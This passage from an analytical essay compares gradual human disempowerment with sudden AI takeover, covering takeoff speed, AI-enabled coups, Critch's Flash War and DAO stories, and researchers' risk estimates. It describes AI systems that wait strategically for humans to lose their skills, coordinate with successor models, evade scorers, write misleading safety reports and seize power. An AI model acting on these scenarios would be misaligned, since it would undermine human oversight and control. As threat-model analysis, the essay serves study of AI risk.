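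This is a good argument that a hostile AI wouldn't choose gradual disempowerment as a strategy, but competition could erode human control even if no AI wanted it to. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that hostile intent isn't necessary, but they point out that delegation alone doesn't prove that people have permanently lost control, because they may still be able to take decisions back. A patient AI would benefit if they couldn't, and it would only have to wait while organisations lost the staff and skills they needed to manage without it.

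Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers replace their models often and the next one may have different goals. An AI that expects to lose its chance might act early, while people could still recover and learn from the attempt. But if its successors are likely to share its goals, it has less reason to hurry. Similarity between models could therefore remove an early warning as well as make a joint revolt easier.

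The agents that attacked Hugging Face left plenty of evidence for investigators. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automatic scorer. She is not sure people will get another warning as clear before it is too late.

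## What fast takeoff avoids and what risks it brings instead

A fast takeoff would leave little time for gradual disempowerment, so someone who feared only the gradual kind might want AI to arrive quickly. But a fast takeoff could pass without any warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack. Disempowerment could instead happen within a single company, or a few people could gain power over everyone else. The gradual process could also resume once the takeoff was over.

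### What a short takeoff leaves intact

If AI adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, the share of firms using AI would rise only from 20% to 24% during a six-month takeoff. Competition would also have little time to displace firms that keep human checks. If those firms started with half of output and firms without the checks grew 50 percentage points a year faster, the firms with checks would still produce 44% after six months. Most people would still have jobs, governments would still depend on their taxes, and soldiers could still refuse orders.

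This would be valuable if the new systems turned out to be safe, because people would still have the bargaining power to demand a share in AI companies. But they would have to do so soon, because that power would weaken as AI spread after the takeoff.

A short takeoff also gives engineers fewer weaker systems to study before they face a dangerous one. Small steps are not automatically safer than one leap, however, because their risks add up. If a takeoff consists of 20 new models and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 18%. If engineers learn enough from each model to halve the risk of the next, the combined chance is only about 2%. But people may also learn the wrong lesson, since a warning about the sixteenth model is easy to dismiss after 15 harmless ones.

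### The same problems inside one laboratory

Both halves of Christiano's story in *What failure looks like* carry over fairly easily to a fast takeoff inside a single laboratory, though he doesn't describe how the problems would arise there.

A laboratory that uses AI to do its research can easily measure a new model's benchmark scores, but it is much harder to tell whether the model has the goals its developers intended. AI systems trained to do research using easy measures like these could make rapid progress on capabilities and write convincing but unreliable reports about safety. A model that sought influence could get it by doing excellent research, since the laboratory would probably give its best systems more computing power and a larger role in training their successors.

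A hypothetical laboratory shows why speed would matter. Its staff can properly review 5,000 experiments a week, and its AI now runs that many. If the AI's output doubles every month, it runs 320,000 experiments a week after six months, and people can review 1.6% of them. If the output doubles every year instead, reaching that volume takes six years, which the laboratory could use to train reviewers and build better tools. If its review capacity doubled every two years, its staff could check 12.5% of the experiments by then.

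A laboratory also has some advantages over a society. Only one organisation needs to change course, and its board can order it to. Outside the laboratory, courts, armies and power stations would still depend on people. The laboratory's staff could resign, refuse to continue or go to a regulator, and their employer would have to take their objections seriously because it needed them. But this leverage is implicit alignment on a small scale, and it would weaken as AI took over the research. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads has risen steeply, which suggests that staff could lose this leverage quickly.

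Outsiders might notice very little, because they can't see which decisions a laboratory has handed to a model it hasn't released. By contrast, a bank's customers can see that it has automated its loans.

### Power in a few people's hands

The leaders of such a laboratory might keep full control of its AI and use it against everyone else. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test and later join a coup. Senior people in a project or a government could also keep for themselves AI that is better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons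 design.

All three routes reduce the number of people whose cooperation a plotter needs, and so the number who might refuse. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is about 0.5%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along is about 59%. Real officers watch one another and may join because they expect the others to, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

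Of the three routes to a coup, exclusive access fits a fast takeoff best, because rivals have had no time to catch up and no other institution has AI good enough to uncover the plan. The other two routes require armies and ministries to have adopted AI already, which takes time. A president in a slow takeoff might command an automated army, whereas after a fast one she would still command human soldiers. A coup therefore remains a danger in a slow takeoff, but it may come from someone with automated forces rather than from whoever controls the leading laboratory.

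A coup of this kind is sudden, but the plotters take power rather than the AI, so it is neither a sudden AI takeover nor gradual disempowerment. It could easily become a sudden AI takeover, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to carry out the plan. They could not have many people supervise it, since most people would object to the coup. This would give an AI with hidden goals an unusually good opportunity to take power for itself.

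To make coups harder, Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI projects forbid the use of their systems for coups, check those systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the strongest models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. Spreading access has a drawback, because competition among several powerful AI projects can erode human control. How serious this is depends on who gets access. Giving a parliament and its auditors the same AI as the executive creates much less commercial pressure than giving it to five rival companies.

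### Critch's fast stories

Critch thinks robust agent-agnostic processes can arise at any takeoff speed. To support this, he devotes the second part of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* to stories of fast takeoff.

In "Flash War", two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically with everything they have, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people monitor the systems and have public orders to retaliate, and a malfunction misleads them into the same war. Critch argues that both versions contain the same process, in which each side answers a major threat with another. Better detectors would make a malfunction less likely but leave the threats in place.

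The two versions are less alike than he suggests. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. A person can doubt a reading for reasons nobody thought to program, but that takes time, and this protection may disappear if each side has only seconds to respond.

Critch accepts that a flash war might be more likely to cause extinction than a slow war, because a slow war gives people more chances to make peace. He adds that a slow war could also destroy humanity, for instance if both sides reluctantly kept building autonomous weapons until nobody was left.

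His other fast story is a fourth version of the Production Web. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make deals by email and keep a cut of the profits. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 90, many can model human institutions extremely reliably, and some run their own AI research. Some start publishing true but carefully chosen news on anonymous websites, which pushes companies into deals with them. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

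The public is delighted. One DAO buys property companies and builds free homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Many homeowners receive cars or yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. At the start of the second year, a DAO persuades the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, partly by threatening their leaders with lethal drones. Three DAOs then start covering the planet with factories. Each factory builds five more a day, so one could become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials. People eventually die for the same reasons as in the slower versions.

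Firms usually take years to adopt AI because they have to reorganise their work around it, which is one reason to doubt that humans could lose influence quickly. In the story, however, the DAOs seek out firms and offer them deals that require little reorganisation. AI that did its own selling could therefore spread much faster than the adoption surveys suggest.

The physical side is harder to believe, because mines and factories need land, permits and equipment. Critch has construction begin within six months, with governments responding weakly because the DAOs appear beneficial. He takes no position on exactly how fast the story could happen. The drones matter even more, because once armed machines visit heads of state, somebody has seized power and the story is no longer one of gradual disempowerment. A gradual process squeezed into two years may be hard to tell apart from a takeover.

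Critch also thinks factories that build factories are more likely to appear when several actors compete, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. He suggests some researchers might start with the fast stories, since machines make most of the decisions in them, which researchers can specify precisely. They could then study what changes when slower humans carry out some of the steps.

### Gradual loss after the takeoff

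A fast takeoff might end without catastrophe, leaving several companies or governments with very powerful AI. The rest of the economy would then start to adopt far better systems than it would have had at the same stage of a slow takeoff. In the selection example, a growth gap ten times as large causes the same damage in a tenth of the time.

Some changes would still happen at human speed in a fast takeoff. Experienced doctors would retire at the usual rate, and voters could choose a new government before most firms had finished reorganising. A government could use this period to give people shares in AI companies or to reserve certain jobs for them. But preserving human skills would help less than in a slow takeoff, because machines would already perform far better than humans.

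If one actor came out of the takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage, competition might not resume. People's influence would then depend on what that actor wanted. Even a benevolent AI might not protect that influence permanently. If its designers had taught it to respect human independence and curiosity, it might let people build less benevolent systems or change its goals.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch describes a gradual loss after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects industries that can serve machines (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight) to flourish, and those that serve people (healthcare, farming, education and entertainment) to languish. This could happen even if every AI obeyed its user, because some users would not care whether humanity survived.

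He calls the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors "successionism", and expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to conclude that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These colleagues are not a random sample, and some may have said things they would never act on. His argument would also work if the people tolerating the process were merely greedy or short-sighted, which is easier to believe.

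Critch proposes protecting the industries that serve people, so that some businesses always profit from keeping people alive. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason, so his interest in the proposal is both sincere and commercial. Protecting these industries might not be enough, because faster-growing machine industries could still outbid hospitals and farms for land and energy.

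Technology that can run an economy without people could probably also produce weapons that kill everyone quickly. If so, a slow industrial decline might rarely have time to finish, and much of what Critch counts as gradual would end in a sudden disaster.

### A larger share or a larger risk

A simple calculation shows how the share of gradual disempowerment in the total risk can come apart from its amount. Let S be the chance of sudden takeover and G the chance of gradual disempowerment, and count every catastrophe under only one of them. The total risk is S + G, and the gradual share is

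G / (S + G)

The table compares a fast takeoff with two possible slow ones. All the figures are invented.

| World | S | G | Total risk | Gradual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 4% | 24% | 17% |
| Slow takeoff that raises gradual risk | 5% | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| Slow takeoff that lowers gradual risk | 1% | 3% | 4% | 75% |

Gradual disempowerment makes up most of the risk in both slow worlds. It is more than twice as likely in the first as in the fast world, but less likely in the second than in the fast world, even though the second has the larger gradual share. The share can rise while the probability of gradual disempowerment (G) falls, as long as the rest of the risk (S) falls by a larger proportion.

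The slow worlds in the table also have a lower total risk, but other figures would reverse this. If a slow takeoff reduced S only to 15% and raised G to 12%, the total would be 27%, more than in the fast world.

G, the probability of gradual disempowerment, can also rise simply because more societies avoid a sudden takeover and remain exposed to the gradual risk. In the fast world, 80% avoid a sudden takeover, and 4 of those 80 points are then lost gradually, a rate of 5%. If a slow takeoff cuts S, the probability of a sudden takeover, to 5% and leaves that rate unchanged, G rises from 4% to 4.75%. Mowshowitz's claim that gradual disempowerment is the baseline in worlds that escape the more dramatic dangers is about this rate among survivors.

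The calculation needs a rule for mixed cases, such as a long loss of control that ends in a coordinated revolt by AI systems. Classifying catastrophes by how they end would add this case to S, while classifying them by cause might add it to G. A coup by people using obedient AI belongs in neither category, and counting it could change the comparison in either direction.

### Which version the authors support

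The last row comes closest to Martin's 2021 view that a slower takeoff makes failures involving many AI systems less dangerous, but reduces the danger from a single misaligned system much more. He thought a slow enough takeoff would make the danger from a single system minimal.

But Martin was comparing one AI system with many, and many systems can also fail suddenly, as in Flash War or a revolt that spreads from one system to the next. His argument supports giving gradual disempowerment a larger share of the risk only if most failures involving many systems would be gradual.

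Christiano's view also points towards the last row. He thinks the economy-wide version of his story makes up more of the risk when takeoff is slow. But he also thinks the underlying problems are worse when progress is fast, so slowing down should make them less severe.

Critch's post suggests that G depends mainly on how companies and countries interact, and much less on speed. In the simplest version of this view, G would be the same in every row, and the gradual share would change only because S changed. But Critch also remarks that slower wars leave more room for peace, which suggests that slowness helps at least somewhat.

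If Kulveit and colleagues are right that incremental AI progress is enough to cause catastrophe, G is well above zero in a slow world, which is consistent with either of the slow rows. They don't argue that G would be lower in a fast world.

None of these writers argues for the claim in the middle row, that a slow takeoff makes gradual disempowerment itself more likely. The best argument for it is that a longer takeoff gives firms more time to delegate, competition more time to select among them, and people more time to lose their skills. But a longer takeoff also gives governments more time to respond, and in Korinek and Suh's model slower automation can protect wages. Anyone who claims that a slow takeoff makes disempowerment more likely has to show that the effects that increase the risk are stronger than those that reduce it.

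### Probabilities that people have stated

In October 2024, Critch estimated an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. He saw a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that led to extinction, with most of that probability falling before 2030. He gave a further 50% chance to extinction through a gradual loss of control, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. That leaves a 15% chance of survival.

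On these figures, the gradual path accounts for 59% of the risk (50 / 85). If humanity survives the first danger, it has a 77% chance of going extinct from the second (50 / 65). Both probabilities are for extinction, so a humanity that stayed alive but powerless would count as surviving. Critch gives a single forecast for the world as he expects it to go, so his numbers don't show how the risks would differ between fast and slow takeoffs.

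Critch wants governments to prevent an early loss of control by forbidding uncontrolled intelligence explosions, in which AI fully automates AI research. Suppose such a rule halved the risk of early loss of control from 35% to 17.5%. If humanity still had a 77% chance of succumbing gradually after avoiding that early loss, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 81%. On his figures, preventing a sudden catastrophe would therefore achieve little unless people also used the extra time to deal with the gradual risk.

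*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports the views of a larger group, the 75 researchers in AI safety and governance who replied out of 135 contacted in August 2020. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario, assuming that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. The scenarios were a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, the two halves of *What failure looks like*, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

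The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for anything else was 20%. The two halves of Christiano's story and the single hostile AI together received a median of 50%. Views differed widely, and every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

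About 69% had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since entering the field. They may have come to doubt a fast takeoff, or to think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

The survey measured how likely respondents thought each scenario was if an AI catastrophe happened, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Two researchers could both give the first half of Christiano's story 12% while one thought a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening and the other thought 50%. Their estimates of the scenario's overall probability would be 0.12% and 6%. The scenario is also only an approximate match for gradual disempowerment, because it required only that people permanently lose "some influence over the future". Some respondents were unsure whether to count disasters that safe AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war.

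In 2025, Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as the alternatives. This estimate is also relative, because he did not say how likely the alternatives were.

In a large survey by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at between 5% and 10%. This estimate doesn't separate sudden from gradual causes.

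Multiplying this range by the 10% to 12.5% from the 2020 survey would put the risk from the first half of Christiano's story at roughly 0.5% to 1.25%. This estimate is very crude, because the two surveys asked different people about different outcomes, and the product of two medians is not necessarily a median. Critch's 50% estimate is between 40 and 100 times as large. His gradual share is about five times the survey's, but his total risk is between 8.5 and 17 times that of the median machine-learning researcher, so most of the difference comes from his higher estimate of the overall risk of an AI catastrophe.
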